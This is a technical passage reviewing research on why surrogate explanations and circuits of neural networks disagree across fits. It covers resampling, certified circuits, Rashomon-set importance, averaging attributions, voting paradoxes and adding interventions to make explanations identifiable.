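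Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, show that the lasso behaves much like the algorithm with random tie-breaking. They simulated an outcome that depended mainly on a hidden variable. The data contained ten equally good noisy stand-ins for that variable, ten features with weaker effects and 80 with none. The lasso tends to pick one stand-in per run, so the selection frequency of each moves towards one in ten. Any one of the stand-ins would have predicted the outcome better than any other feature, but many of the weak features were selected more often.

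Their remedy is to group similar features and count how often the algorithm picks at least one member of the group. In the loan example, the group {marital status, tax filing} would score 100% under either way of breaking ties. This recovers the "or" claim that the two trees share. But it only works if someone knows which features to group, or can estimate the groups from correlations between features. With circuits, it's much less clear which sets of edges can replace each other.

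### Generating new inputs instead of resampling old ones

When the target is a network, or any other model one can run, one can generate and label new inputs, as TREPAN does, instead of reusing a fixed data set. *Approximation Trees* (Zhou, Zhou and Hooker, 2018) uses this to stabilise surrogate trees. Tree-growing algorithms choose one question at a time, and if a small change in the data changes an early question, everything below it may change too. At each point in the tree, the paper's method generates inputs that resemble the real data and finds the question that best separates the model's outputs. Then, for every rival question, it estimates the probability that a fresh batch of inputs would have favoured the rival. If these probabilities add up to more than a chosen limit, such as 5%, it generates more inputs and tries again. When two questions are nearly tied, this can require an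 enormous number of inputs, so the method sets a maximum and, if it gets there, takes whichever question is ahead.

Lu and Lee (2022), in *Distillation Decision Tree*, distinguish between stability in the feature that repeated fits ask about and stability in the cut-off they choose. Fits might all ask about income, for instance, but put the cut-off anywhere between $30,000 and $50,000. Lu and Lee prove that if a feature has a single best cut-off, the fitted one converges to it as the number of generated inputs n grows, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If several cut-offs are equally good, the fitted one keeps jumping among them however large n gets, which they call split oscillation. Likewise, if two features tie, repeated fits keep switching between them. Their algorithm therefore fits each question about 100 times and uses the most common result.

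Both of these methods are specific to trees. Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, compare whole surrogates, which can be trees, rule lists or formulas. They collect many candidates, group those with the same structure, and take the best of each group. Then they ask how many inputs it would take for the current winner to keep winning. To separate it from one rival, the number of inputs must exceed

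$$n' = \frac{2\,z_\alpha^2\,\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

where d is the gap between the average errors of the two surrogates, σ² is the variance of the difference between their errors across inputs, and z_α is about 1.64 if one accepts a 5% risk of a different winner. Say that one surrogate disagrees with the network on 3.0% of inputs and another on 3.1%, and that on 4% of inputs exactly one of them is right about the network. Then σ² is about 0.04 and the formula gives about 216,000 inputs. If the gap were a full percentage point, about 2,200 would be enough.

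They tested the method on breast-cancer data with 30 measurements of cell nuclei. They trained a random forest once, kept it fixed, and distilled it 100 times into trees at most three questions deep, generating 1,000 new inputs each time. Two trees counted as the same structure if they used the same features in the same positions, whatever the cut-offs. The most common structure appeared in only 11 of the 100 repetitions. When the method could add inputs, up to 100,000, that structure appeared in 94. With the question-by-question method from *Approximation Trees*, the most common structure on the same data appeared in only 14% of repetitions.

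The improvement depends on keeping the trees small. With trees seven questions deep, the 2022 method no longer made the structures more stable, because too many candidates had nearly the same error and the test needed more inputs than anyone could generate. The method also does not account for the possibility that retraining would produce a different forest. This matters if the goal is to learn about cancer rather than to explain this particular forest.

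### Certified Circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, apply resampling to circuits. A circuit-finding algorithm needs a set of examples of the behaviour in question, such as 50 photographs of crocodiles, and swapping a few of the examples can change the circuit. Their method can be used with any such algorithm. It deletes each example at random with probability p_del, runs the algorithm on whatever is left, and repeats this 1,000 times. Each component of the network, which may be an edge or a unit, thus gets 1,000 votes on whether it belongs in the circuit. With a threshold τ, there are three possible outcomes:

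- **in**, if the probability that the algorithm includes the component is above τ;
- **out**, if the probability that it excludes the component is above τ;
- **abstain**, if neither is the case.

The final circuit consists of the components whose probability of appearing in a run's circuit is above τ. These probabilities are only estimated from 1,000 runs, so each component must pass a statistical test of whether its probability is above τ, with an overall error rate of 0.1%.

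The method then gives a radius, which is the number of examples one could add, remove or replace without overturning a component's vote:

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{del}} \right\rfloor$$

With τ = 0.9 and p_del = 0.9, this is log 0.6 / log 0.9 = 4.8, rounded down to 4. To see why, suppose someone changes r of the examples. With probability p_del^r, the random deletion removes all of them, and the algorithm gets the same input as it would have without the changes. So the changes can shift a component's inclusion probability by at most 1 − p_del^r. For four changes, that is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34. A component that started above 0.90 therefore stays above 0.55 and keeps its majority. With a fifth change, it could fall to 0.49.

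Anani and colleagues make the stronger claim that the certified circuit itself stays the same within the radius, but they prove only that the majority vote on each certified component stays the same. A component that fell from 0.90 to 0.56 would still have a majority but would no longer be above τ, so the method would abstain and leave it out of the circuit.

They compared certified circuits with ordinary ones from a single run of the same algorithm, using the circuit size that gave each method its highest accuracy. For ResNet-101, an image classifier, they measured how often the circuit for each of 100 image classes recognised images of that class when everything outside the circuit was set to zero. Certified circuits got 95% right with 34% of the units, and ordinary ones got 83% right with 70% of the units. On photographs selected because they fool image classifiers, certified circuits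 got 94% right and ordinary ones 60%. For GPT-2, both kinds of circuit were always right on the John-and-Mary task, but the certified circuit used 13% of the edges and the ordinary one 30%. On a vision transformer, certification made little difference, and the peak accuracies were within about two percentage points of each other.

On ResNet-101, a majority vote over the same 1,000 runs did better than a single run but clearly worse than certification. Certification's gain therefore comes partly from its strict threshold, not just from pooling many runs. Researchers use a rule much like this majority vote to look for a common core among circuits in language models.

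But these accuracy figures don't measure faithfulness. The full ResNet-101 gets only 7% of the classifier-fooling photographs right, so a circuit that gets 94% right must disagree with the network on at least 87% of them. Each circuit is also tested only on images of its own class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would get a perfect score on crocodiles. The results suggest that certification removes components that compete with the right answer. That could be useful, but a good surrogate should also reproduce the network's mistakes. The John-and-Mary result is better evidence of faithfulness because the full network and the smaller circuit are both always right, so they give the same answers.

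The size of the radius also needs careful interpretation. On some of the language tasks, it reaches 42 to 59 changes with a set of only 100 prompts. Anani and colleagues get radii this large by deleting each prompt with probability 0.99, so a run uses one prompt on average. The prompts for each task come from a template and closely resemble each other, so it isn't surprising that the algorithm finds nearly the same edges whichever prompt is left.

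### Repeatable and unique

Resampling shows that a procedure gives the same answer again. It doesn't show that this answer is the only one that matches the network. The two questions have different mathematical forms. A fitting algorithm looks for the best surrogate,

$$h^* = \arg\min_{h \in H} d(h, g)$$

and with more inputs it finds h* more reliably. The Rashomon set contains every h with d(h, g) ≤ ε, and more inputs drawn in the same way don't make it any smaller, because they don't change how well each surrogate matches the network overall.

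The two surrogates that disagree with the network on 3.0% and 3.1% of inputs are both well within a tolerance of 5%. With 1,000 inputs per fit, each is nearly as likely to be chosen as the other, and a researcher who repeats the fit will notice that the result is unstable. With a million inputs, the first is chosen practically every time, but whatever the second implies about the network is as well supported as before. In this case, the larger sample has removed the only visible sign that there was an alternative.

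Something like this probably happened with the breast-cancer data. The tree that appeared in 94 of the 100 repetitions first splits on the radius of the nuclei, and the trees in the other six first split on their perimeter. When Zhou and colleagues distilled the same forest into rule lists, the first rule of the most common list used area and radius. That list appeared in 33 repetitions, a list that began with area alone in 21, and one that began with area and perimeter in nine. With more inputs, the list with area and radius appeared in all 100. For a roughly round nucleus, radius, perimeter and area give almost the same information. The extra inputs determined which of these near-duplicates had a slight advantage, but a doctor who read the result might conclude that the forest relies on radius and not on perimeter.

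Circuits have the same problem, and alternative circuits can differ much more. Chen and colleagues found their second, almost entirely different GPT-2 circuit only by penalising the reuse of edges. Without such a penalty, nothing steers an algorithm toward that circuit, however many prompts one deletes. Anani and colleagues ran their procedure 40 times on ResNet-101 with different random seeds, and two runs shared about 97% of their units for an average class. All 40 runs used the same circuit-finding algorithm, so this overlap is little evidence of what a different algorithm would have found.

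The refits are only a sample of the good surrogates, so they can show that a property isn't shared by all of them, but not that it is. Repeated runs of one algorithm are a particularly narrow sample. A threshold of 90% also keeps parts that are missing from up to a tenth of the refits.

Whether a surrogate tree needs to be reproducible depends on what it is for. Zhou and colleagues point out in *Approximation Trees* that if a tree replaces the original model, it explains its own predictions, even if its structure is partly due to chance. If the tree is supposed to reveal something about the original model, they require it to be reproducible. That seems right as a minimum, since an explanation that changes with the random seed can't be trusted. But two research groups using different algorithms could each get a reproducible tree, and the two trees could still contradict each other.

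### Resampling the whole Rashomon set

An obvious response is to resample and compute every good model each time, instead of just one. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) do this for models fitted to data, partly because the Rashomon set is itself unstable when data are scarce. From 124 data points, they drew 500 bootstrap samples (samples of the same size, drawn with replacement) and listed all the good decision trees for each one. The number of good trees ranged from ten to over ten thousand. The reliance of good trees on a particular feature ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one sample and from 0.33 to 0.36 in another. An analyst would therefore report that every good tree uses the feature if given the second sample, but not the first.

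Their method computes, for each bootstrap sample b, the share of good models whose reliance φⱼ on feature j is at most k, and then averages these shares over the samples:

$$RID_j(k) = \mathbb{E}_b\left[\frac{|\{f \in R_b : \phi_j(f) \le k\}|}{|R_b|}\right]$$

The result is a distribution of reliance values for each feature. In simulations where the process that generated the data was known, intervals computed from a single data set contained that process's reliance on a feature, measured on new data, 95% of the time. Each of the comparison methods almost always missed this value for at least one feature.

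This does deal with the problem of hidden alternatives. In the loan example, the distribution for marital status would have half its weight at 0.5, from tree A, and half at 0, from tree B, and more data wouldn't change that. But a distribution supports weaker claims than unanimity does, as the paper's main application shows. Donnelly and colleagues looked for genes whose activity predicts how much HIV RNA an infected cell contains. The top gene, LINC00486, had a reliance above zero in 78.4% of good trees, averaged over 738 bootstrap samples. They present this as evidence that the gene is "necessary for good models". But about a fifth of good trees don't rely on it, and the range of reliance values included zero in 96.2% of the bootstrap samples, so the claim that it is necessary for every good tree is false. The gene may still deserve a laboratory experiment, which is what they wanted the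 ranking for.

The 78.4% also comes from counting trees, so it has the drawbacks of any such count. The method treats each feature separately, so it loses "or" claims, as separate ranges do.

Donnelly and colleagues use the good models to learn about the process that generated the data. They assume that if the models' losses are distributed much like the true process's loss, then the models' reliance on each feature is distributed much like the true process's. They argue that this is realistic for linear models, among others. The assumption fails when features are interchangeable. If the lender's network uses only marital status, both trees match it perfectly and so have the same losses as the network, but tree B doesn't rely on marital status at all.

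Someone mainly worried about sampling noise can keep the unanimity rule and widen the tolerance by a calculated margin, as *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* does. With a network, one can also generate more inputs. As more are added, the Rashomon sets from different samples become nearly identical, so resampling the inputs adds very little. The Rashomon Importance Distribution then amounts to a tally over a single Rashomon set in which every good surrogate counts equally.

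## Averaging explanations over many surrogates

Another option when surrogates give different attributions is to average the attributions. In the loan example, suppose half of all applicants get approved. For an approved applicant, tree A gives marital status a SHAP value of 0.5 and tax filing a value of 0, and tree B does the reverse. The average is 0.25 for each feature. Averaging always produces an attribution, even when the surrogates have no feature in common.

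### Cancelling noise

If each surrogate's attribution is the right value plus an independent error with mean zero, averaging M surrogates divides the variance of the error by M. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) gives an example for models fitted to data. It simulates credit scores from a known linear formula with four independent features and trains five kinds of model on them, all with low error. By the average size of its SHAP values, credit utilisation should have an importance of 25 points and delinquencies 24, but two of the five models put delinquencies first. Averaging the five models gives 23.4 for utilisation and 23.2 for delinquencies, which is the right order by a small margin. Over all four features, the average is off by 0.7 points per feature, and the best single model by 0.9.

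But all five models put utilisation below 25, so the average does too. Averaging removes errors that differ from model to model and keeps the ones they share.

For SHAP, the average also has an exact meaning. SHAP values are linear in the model, so the attributions of a sum of models are the sums of their attributions. Let h_E be the model that outputs the average prediction of h₁ to h_M. Then

$$\phi(h_E, x) = \phi\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_k h_k,\ x\Big) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_k \phi(h_k, x)$$

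The averaged explanation is therefore the explanation of the averaged model, which is often a good model. Its mismatch, when measured by squared error, can't exceed the average mismatch of its members, and in Laberge and colleagues' toy experiment it had a lower error than any of the five networks.

This doesn't work for every measure of importance. In the loan example, if model reliance is measured as a difference in squared error instead of a ratio, tree A's reliance on marital status is 0.5 and tree B's is 0, which average to 0.25. The averaged model's reliance is 0.125, because scrambling marital status moves its output half as much as tree A's, so the resulting squared error is a quarter as large.

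### Averaging values or ranks

In *Effects of Uncertainty on the Quality of Feature Importance Explanations*, Shaikhina, Bhatt and colleagues (2021) averaged the attributions themselves. They trained many models on random subsamples of the data, computed each model's attributions for an input, and reported each feature's mean attribution, with the variance across models as an uncertainty score. They proved the identity above for Shapley values, and its two sides agreed to five decimal places on ensembles of 10 to 100 neural networks. On income data, the uncertainty score was more than five times as large for inputs on which the models' predictions varied unusually widely. Adding models beyond about 60 barely changed the score.

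Schulz, Poyiadzi and Santos-Rodriguez (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Explanations*, average ranks instead, and their models are surrogates for networks. In one experiment, they divided a photograph into eight regions and used LIME to fit linear surrogates to the outputs of five image classifiers on altered versions of the photograph. They repeated this with new alterations to get 100 or 200 surrogates. For each surrogate, they ranked the regions by coefficient, from lowest to highest, and then reported each region's mean rank.

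Their uncertainty score, ordinal consensus, is 1 if all surrogates give a region the same rank, about 0.5 if the ranks are spread evenly, and 0 if half the surrogates rank it first and half last. The standard formula for m features is

$$C = 1 - \frac{2}{m-1}\sum_{k=1}^{m-1}\min(F_k,\ 1 - F_k)$$

where F_k is the share of surrogates that put the feature in one of the first k places. The score depends on how far apart the ranks are, so it can be high when surrogates flatly disagree about which of two features matters more. If half the surrogates rank a feature first out of 20 and the other half rank it second, its consensus is 0.95.

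Schulz and colleagues found that consensus rose when they gave each surrogate more altered images, but not when they fitted more surrogates. As with resampling, this consensus doesn't rule out other surrogates that match the network just as well.

### What averaging adds to unanimity

Laberge and colleagues prove that neither kind of average contradicts their partial order, as long as all the averaged models are in the Rashomon set. If one feature has a larger attribution than another in every model, and neither feature's attribution changes sign between models, the first feature also has the larger average attribution. The same is true of ranks.

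An average keeps every comparison on which the surrogates are unanimous, but it also ranks the pairs they disagree about. Laberge and colleagues object that users can't tell which comparisons in the final ranking to rely on. They consider the variance too pessimistic a guide and ordinal consensus too optimistic. In their toy experiment, x₁ and x₂ each had a consensus of 0.87, even though the second-best network reversed their order.

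### An average of two single-feature trees

In the loan example, the average of 0.25 for each feature correctly explains the averaged model, (x₁ + x₂)/2. That model uses both features and gives half an approval to an applicant who is married but files separately. Neither tree uses both features or gives half approvals.

Linearity also gives the exact error of an averaged explanation. If g is the network, then

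$$\phi(g, x) - \phi(h_E, x) = \phi(g - h_E,\ x)$$

so the error is the attribution of the difference between the network and the averaged model. Suppose the network uses only marital status. The difference is then (x₁ − x₂)/2, which is zero on every available record, but for an approved applicant its attributions are 0.25 for marital status and −0.25 for tax filing. This is possible because SHAP also runs the models on made-up applicants, such as married people who file separately, and nobody measured the mismatch on those. More surrogates wouldn't help unless they changed the averaged model.

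The average also depends on how many surrogates of each kind there are. If a fitting algorithm's tie-breaking produces tree A 90 times and tree B 10 times, the averages become 0.45 and 0.05. Shaikhina and colleagues allow weighting models by how likely or accurate they are, but this makes no difference when both trees match the network perfectly.

Attributions with opposite signs can cancel out. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) gives the example of three attributions for one feature, v, v and −2v. Their average is zero, which suggests that the feature is irrelevant, even though each attribution has a size of at least v. The paper combines different attribution methods applied to one network, and it avoids this problem by ranking features by absolute value first. The same cancellation can occur when averaging over three surrogates, but ranking by absolute value hides their disagreement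 about the direction of the effect.

### Votes that contradict each other

Majority voting on each pair of features can give a circular ranking, as in the earlier example, where three surrogates rank the features A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Averaging the ranks gives a three-way tie instead, since every feature has a mean rank of 2. Averaging attributions usually breaks the tie for an arbitrary reason. If each surrogate gives its features attributions of 3, 2 and 1 in rank order, but the first surrogate's are all 10% larger, the averages are 2.10 for A, 2.07 for B and 2.03 for C. A then ranks above C, although two of the three surrogates rank C above A.

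Averaging ranks can also reverse an order that most surrogates agree on. Suppose three surrogates rank features as A > B > C and two rank them as B > C > A. Three of the five rank A above B, but A's mean rank is 1.8 and B's is 1.6, so B comes first. If the analyst leaves out C, A's mean rank becomes 1.4 and B's stays at 1.6, so A comes first, even though each surrogate still ranks A and B in the same order as before.

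Social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences, has long dealt with such problems. Ranking by mean rank is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) points out that the Borda count can pass over an option that beats every other in pairwise votes, and that by Arrow's impossibility theorem every voting rule gives up some desirable property. When *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (2025) combined rankings from several explanation methods, a weighted sum gave better results than a rule based on pairwise votes.

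Majority votes on yes/no claims can also contradict each other. Suppose the auditor in the loan example also allows trees with two questions, and finds tree C, which approves applicants who are married and file jointly and also matches every record. Two of the three trees use marital status (A and C) and two use tax filing (B and C), but only C uses both. An auditor who accepts every majority verdict must conclude that the network uses marital status, that it uses tax filing, and that it doesn't use both.

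The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit studied this pattern, known as the discursive dilemma, in group decisions. They proved that no way of combining judgments can always give a consistent verdict on every claim while treating all judges alike and applying the same rule to every claim. The unanimity rule stays consistent by giving no verdict on many claims. The claims it accepts can't contradict each other because they are all true of a single surrogate, such as tree A.

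### Ten good models and a known answer

In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) tested whether averaging explanations brings them closer to the process that generated the data. They chose this target because they were worried about business researchers who treat explanations of a model as facts about customers or markets. In a later version of the paper, they simulated 81 data sets of 5,000 points each, varying the number of features and the degree of correlation and complexity. For each data set, they took the ten best models from several families, including boosted trees, random forests and neural networks, all within three percentage points of the best accuracy.

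They averaged the ten models' attributions for each input and scored the result on direction alignment and strength alignment. Direction alignment is how often changing a feature moves its attribution in the same direction as the true outcome. Strength alignment is the correlation between the resulting ranking of features and the true one.

Averaging improved strength alignment for LIME. Its effect on direction alignment for SHAP is unclear, because the main text reports an improvement but the appendix reports a significant drop. Even after averaging, the scores had a long tail of bad results, and the explanations for some data sets were badly wrong.

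An earlier version of the paper used an easier problem, a simulated loan data set with independent features and a linear rule. Averaging explanations over ten neural networks made LIME significantly better at recovering the signs of the effects but made no significant difference to SHAP. Averaging 100 LIME runs on a single network also helped. This fits the noise argument, because LIME's explanations vary with its random seed and averaging reduces that variation.

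A similar test for surrogates of a network would compare their averaged attributions with the network's own. SHAP needs only a model's outputs, so researchers can often compute the network's SHAP values without surrogates.

### Reporting ties

The strongest recent defence of averaging is *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), which gives machine-checked proofs that when features are collinear (carry nearly the same information), no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. For example, if two features are interchangeable, one training run may produce a model that relies more on the first, and another run a model that relies more on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each model and always places one feature above the other must then flip between runs, up to half the time. To avoid flipping, it must either be wrong about one of the models or rank the features as tied.

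The paper's method, DASH, averages SHAP values over an ensemble and reports ties for symmetric features. It has the lowest variance of any unbiased way to combine the attributions. Averaging over only a few models will rarely produce an exact tie, so the paper also provides a statistical test for whether a gap between two features is real.

This answers much of the criticism from Laberge and colleagues. With enough networks, such a method should report a tie between x₁ and x₂ in their toy experiment, much as the partial order leaves the pair unranked. However, readers may take a tie to mean that each model relies on the two features equally, which is false of both tree A and tree B. If the network uses only marital status, the tie is wrong even though it is stable.

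### Prediction and spread

Defenders of averaging can also point out that an average may be useful without being true of any one model. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) found that the average of 60 networks' predictions matched people's judgments of an image's authenticity better than any single network's predictions did. Li found that a system predicted customer churn, patient survival and clicks better when its inputs included a combined set of explanations that a language model had written in ordinary language.

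If someone uses the averaged model to make decisions, its averaged SHAP values correctly explain those decisions, but they may take a lot of computation. For the 60 image networks, explaining one image with a different attribution method took several hours, and LIME was not a workable substitute. For an auditor of a lender's existing network, the average explains a model that the lender doesn't use.

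An average can also serve as a summary if it comes with a measure of how much the models differ. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) compared the rankings from similarly accurate models of driving scenes using Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical and near 0 when they have almost nothing in common. The average W was 0.32 for one type of model and 0.07 for the other. One can compute mean ranks in both cases, but at 0.07 they spread out only about a quarter as much as they would if the models agreed completely, so their order means little.

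There is some evidence that agreement predicts accuracy. Across the 81 simulated data sets, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.79 between how much the ten models' SHAP rankings agreed and how well those rankings matched the truth. For the direction of effects, the correlation was only 0.33. For single predictions, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) recommends averaging the agreement over all pairs of models, reporting the explanation if the average is above 0.7, and flagging it as uncertain if the average is below 0.5. For one defendant in the COMPAS data, five models all predicted a high risk, but their explanations had an average agreement of only 0.38. A high average can still hide a model whose explanation differs from the rest. If four of five models agree perfectly and each has an agreement of 0.3 with the fifth, the average is 0.72.

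A mean and a variance can be enough to show that all the surrogates in a sample agree on the sign of a feature's attribution. Let s be the standard deviation of the attribution across M surrogates, computed by dividing by M. No attribution can be further than s√(M − 1) from the mean, so all M must have the same sign if the mean is further than that from zero. To guarantee agreement, the mean has to be more than 2s from zero with five surrogates, and more than about 7.7s with 60. The guarantee doesn't extend to surrogates outside the sample.

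Comparing two features requires the variance of the difference between their attributions. In the earlier example, the features have attributions of 1 and 2 in one model and 3 and 4 in another. Each feature has a standard deviation of 1, but the difference is 1 in both models, so its variance is zero and both models rank the features the same way. Shaikhina and colleagues report variances for single features, which don't reveal this agreement.

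Across trees A and B, the attributions to marital status and tax filing each have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.25. These figures don't rule out a tree that ignores marital status. The sum of the two attributions, however, is 0.5 in both trees, so its variance is zero. An auditor who reports the sum and its variance therefore shows that each tree uses marital status or tax filing, which the separate averages don't show.

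## Adding tests and narrowing the surrogate family

Unanimity, resampling and averaging all take the set of surrogates that pass the tests as given. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats disagreement within that set as a sign that the researcher asked too few questions or allowed too many kinds of answer. In the loan example, an auditor could send the network an invented applicant who is married but files separately. Tree A approves this applicant and tree B refuses, so the network's answer will rule out one of them. If the auditor also sends an unmarried applicant who files jointly, the two answers show how the network uses marital status and tax filing. The network may approve only the first applicant (it uses marital status), only the second (it uses tax filing), both (either is enough) or neither (it requires both). In the last two cases no single-question tree matches both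 answers, so the auditor has to allow larger trees.

### What makes an explanation identifiable

In the paper, an interpretability task consists of the distribution of questions μ and the error measure D from the first section, plus a class of allowed explanations. The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest expected error, L_μ, apart from differences the researcher has decided in advance to ignore. The same network can therefore have a single best explanation for one set of questions and thousands for another. As with resampling, drawing more samples of the same questions doesn't make a task identifiable. The lowest achievable error is also worth reporting, since even a unique best explanation can have a high error.

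Ties between explanations have two sources, and the paper recommends a different remedy for each. The first is underspecification, where many explanations fit the same observations. It mainly affects methods that only predict, such as training a small classifier to read a concept off a network's internal activity, and the remedy is to restrict the class of explanations. The second is overdetermination, where the network itself contains several mechanisms, each sufficient to produce the behaviour. The remedy is to ask richer questions, usually by intervening on particular parts of the network.

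The remedies don't always match the sources so neatly. The two trees are underspecified because the records don't distinguish between them, but an added question breaks the tie. Restricting the family to trees about marital status would also leave only one tree, but the restriction would give the auditor no reason to believe that tree.

### Two pathways, worked through

The paper's example of overdetermination is the tiny network from the first section, which outputs "A or B", where A and B both copy the input X. Only the empty circuit, which always outputs 0, fails the ordinary faithfulness test. {A} and {B} are the smallest circuits that pass, and they share no nodes.

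The tests can also include questions about what happens when someone sets a node to a fixed value. A circuit that leaves out a node predicts that changing that node has no effect.

| Intervention | Network's output | {A} predicts | {B} predicts | {A, B} predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | X | X | X |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | X | 0 | X | X |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 1 |
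| Set B to 0 | X | X | 0 | X |

Setting A to 1 rules out {B}, which is wrong whenever X is 0. Setting A to 0 rules out {A}, which is wrong whenever X is 1. Only {A, B} matches every row, so the task is now identifiable.

One of these runs is already part of the ordinary test of {B}, in which a researcher zeroes A and checks that the output still equals X. {A} predicts an output of 0 for the same run. So the test that each small circuit passed already contained evidence against the other, but nobody required a single circuit to account for both runs.

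Removing questions can't produce a unique answer in this way. Let Z(μ) be the set of explanations that answer every question in μ exactly. If μ′ contains all the questions in μ and some more, then

$$Z(\mu') \subseteq Z(\mu)$$

because an explanation that gets all the questions right also gets any subset of them right. Dropping questions can only let more explanations in.

This guarantee holds only for exact matches. With a tolerance above zero, adding questions can enlarge the set, because L_μ is an average. A surrogate with an error of 6% fails a 5% tolerance. If we then add questions it answers perfectly until they make up half the test, its error drops to 3% and it passes. Setting a separate tolerance for each kind of question avoids this.

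Whether the extra questions matter depends on what the explanation is for. A and B always have the same value in normal use, so {A} is enough to predict outputs. But if someone relied on {A} and deleted node A to stop the behaviour, the behaviour would continue unchanged.

### Every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations pass the usual tests. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively, trained on logical functions such as XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

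They first looked for circuits, then interpreted them. A circuit counted as perfect if it gave the right output on every validation example when run by itself. An interpretation assigned each neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with the neuron's activity. One network with two hidden layers of three neurons had 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, about 45,500 in total.

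They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for places in the network that might carry it out. They tested each placement with interchange interventions, which run the network on one input, overwrite some neurons with the values they had on a second input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. This tests more than ordinary faithfulness does, and it separates the candidates in the two-pathway example. In the XOR network, however, two candidate algorithms both passed perfectly, with a total of 159 different placements.

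As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations went from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. The circuit counts are too low because the search skipped circuits that kept most of the network. Training a network on more functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions, perhaps because it left less spare capacity.

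In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues could search only the last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits.

A similar problem occurs in language models, where separate sets of neurons can each be enough to change an answer. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) studied two-step questions, such as one leading from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. Overwriting 12 selected neurons with their values from a question whose answer is Simba usually made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. Among the questions where overwriting all 12 changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone in 3 of 10 cases for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for a third. Changing an answer is less than a circuit has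 to do.

### Different explanations or different labels

Some of these explanations are less different than the counts suggest. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list four formulas that passed the interchange test. Two of them are "at least one input is 1, and not both" and "it is not the case that both are 1 or neither is". These two use the same neurons, but the gates read as "not both" and "at least one" in the first formula are read as "both" and "neither" in the second. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 on those neurons turns one explanation into the other. Other differences are real. For example, either of two neurons can serve as the "at least one" gate.

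A count of rival explanations therefore needs a rule for when two of them are the same. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those models, so they estimate equivalence with a procedure that compares two networks, h₁ and h₂:

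1. Make variants of each network by altering parts outside its circuit, which should leave its interpretation unchanged.
2. Check whether h₁'s internal activity is closer to that of its own variant than to that of h₂, and do the same for h₂. Closeness here means how well a linear function can convert one network's activity into the other's.
3. Repeat this many times. If each network is closer to its own variant only half the time, the score is 1. If it always is, the score is 0.

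They tried this on six hand-written algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10, with 100 networks for each. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two look for duplicates. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. Different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with each other but only 0.01 with the duplicate-finding ones. On the John-and-Mary task, the average between GPT-2 and Pythia models was 0.13, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. Earlier studies had also found different circuits in the two families.

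This procedure could remove duplicates from a list of explanations, but it doesn't choose between those that really differ. Two interpretations that aren't equivalent can still share an implementation, which may be the network under study. Sun and Toneva identify this overlap with the non-uniqueness that Méloux and colleagues found. The procedure also has to start from a circuit, which determines the parts it may alter, and the dispute may be over which circuit to choose. Finally, whether two explanations count as the same depends on the level of detail. {A} and {B} are the same if all that matters is that one node copies the input, but different if it matters which node does.

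### Choosing which tests to add

It is obvious which interventions to try in the two-pathway network, but usually not in a large network, and the most common experiments have systematic gaps. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) studies experiments that overwrite one part of a network at a time. Such an experiment can't distinguish two hypotheses about how the output depends on the parts if they agree in every internal state it reaches. When X is 1 in the two-pathway network, zeroing either A or B alone leaves the output unchanged, so a researcher who changes only one node at a time might conclude that neither matters.

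They calculate the size of the gap for an idealised case in which parts influence each other linearly and the output is a cubic polynomial in the activity of k parts. Such a polynomial has (k+3)(k+2)(k+1)/6 free coefficients, but changing one part at a time gives only 3k + 1 independent constraints. This leaves 30% of the coefficients undetermined with two parts (7 constraints for 10 coefficients) and 71.4% with five parts (16 constraints for 56 coefficients).

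To close part of the gap, Kadu and colleagues propose four measurements for each pair of parts. Let Y(u, v) be the output with the first part overwritten by u and the second by v, and let c mean that a part keeps its normal value. Then compute

$$T = Y(u,v) - Y(u,c) - Y(c,v) + Y(c,c)$$

T is zero if the two effects add up. For the two-pathway network with X = 1 and both nodes zeroed, it is 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1, which reveals the backup. On pairs of attention heads from GPT-2's John-and-Mary circuit, T was typically 2.6% of the second head's usual effect, so measuring the heads one at a time was nearly right, although T could reach about 17% in individual states.

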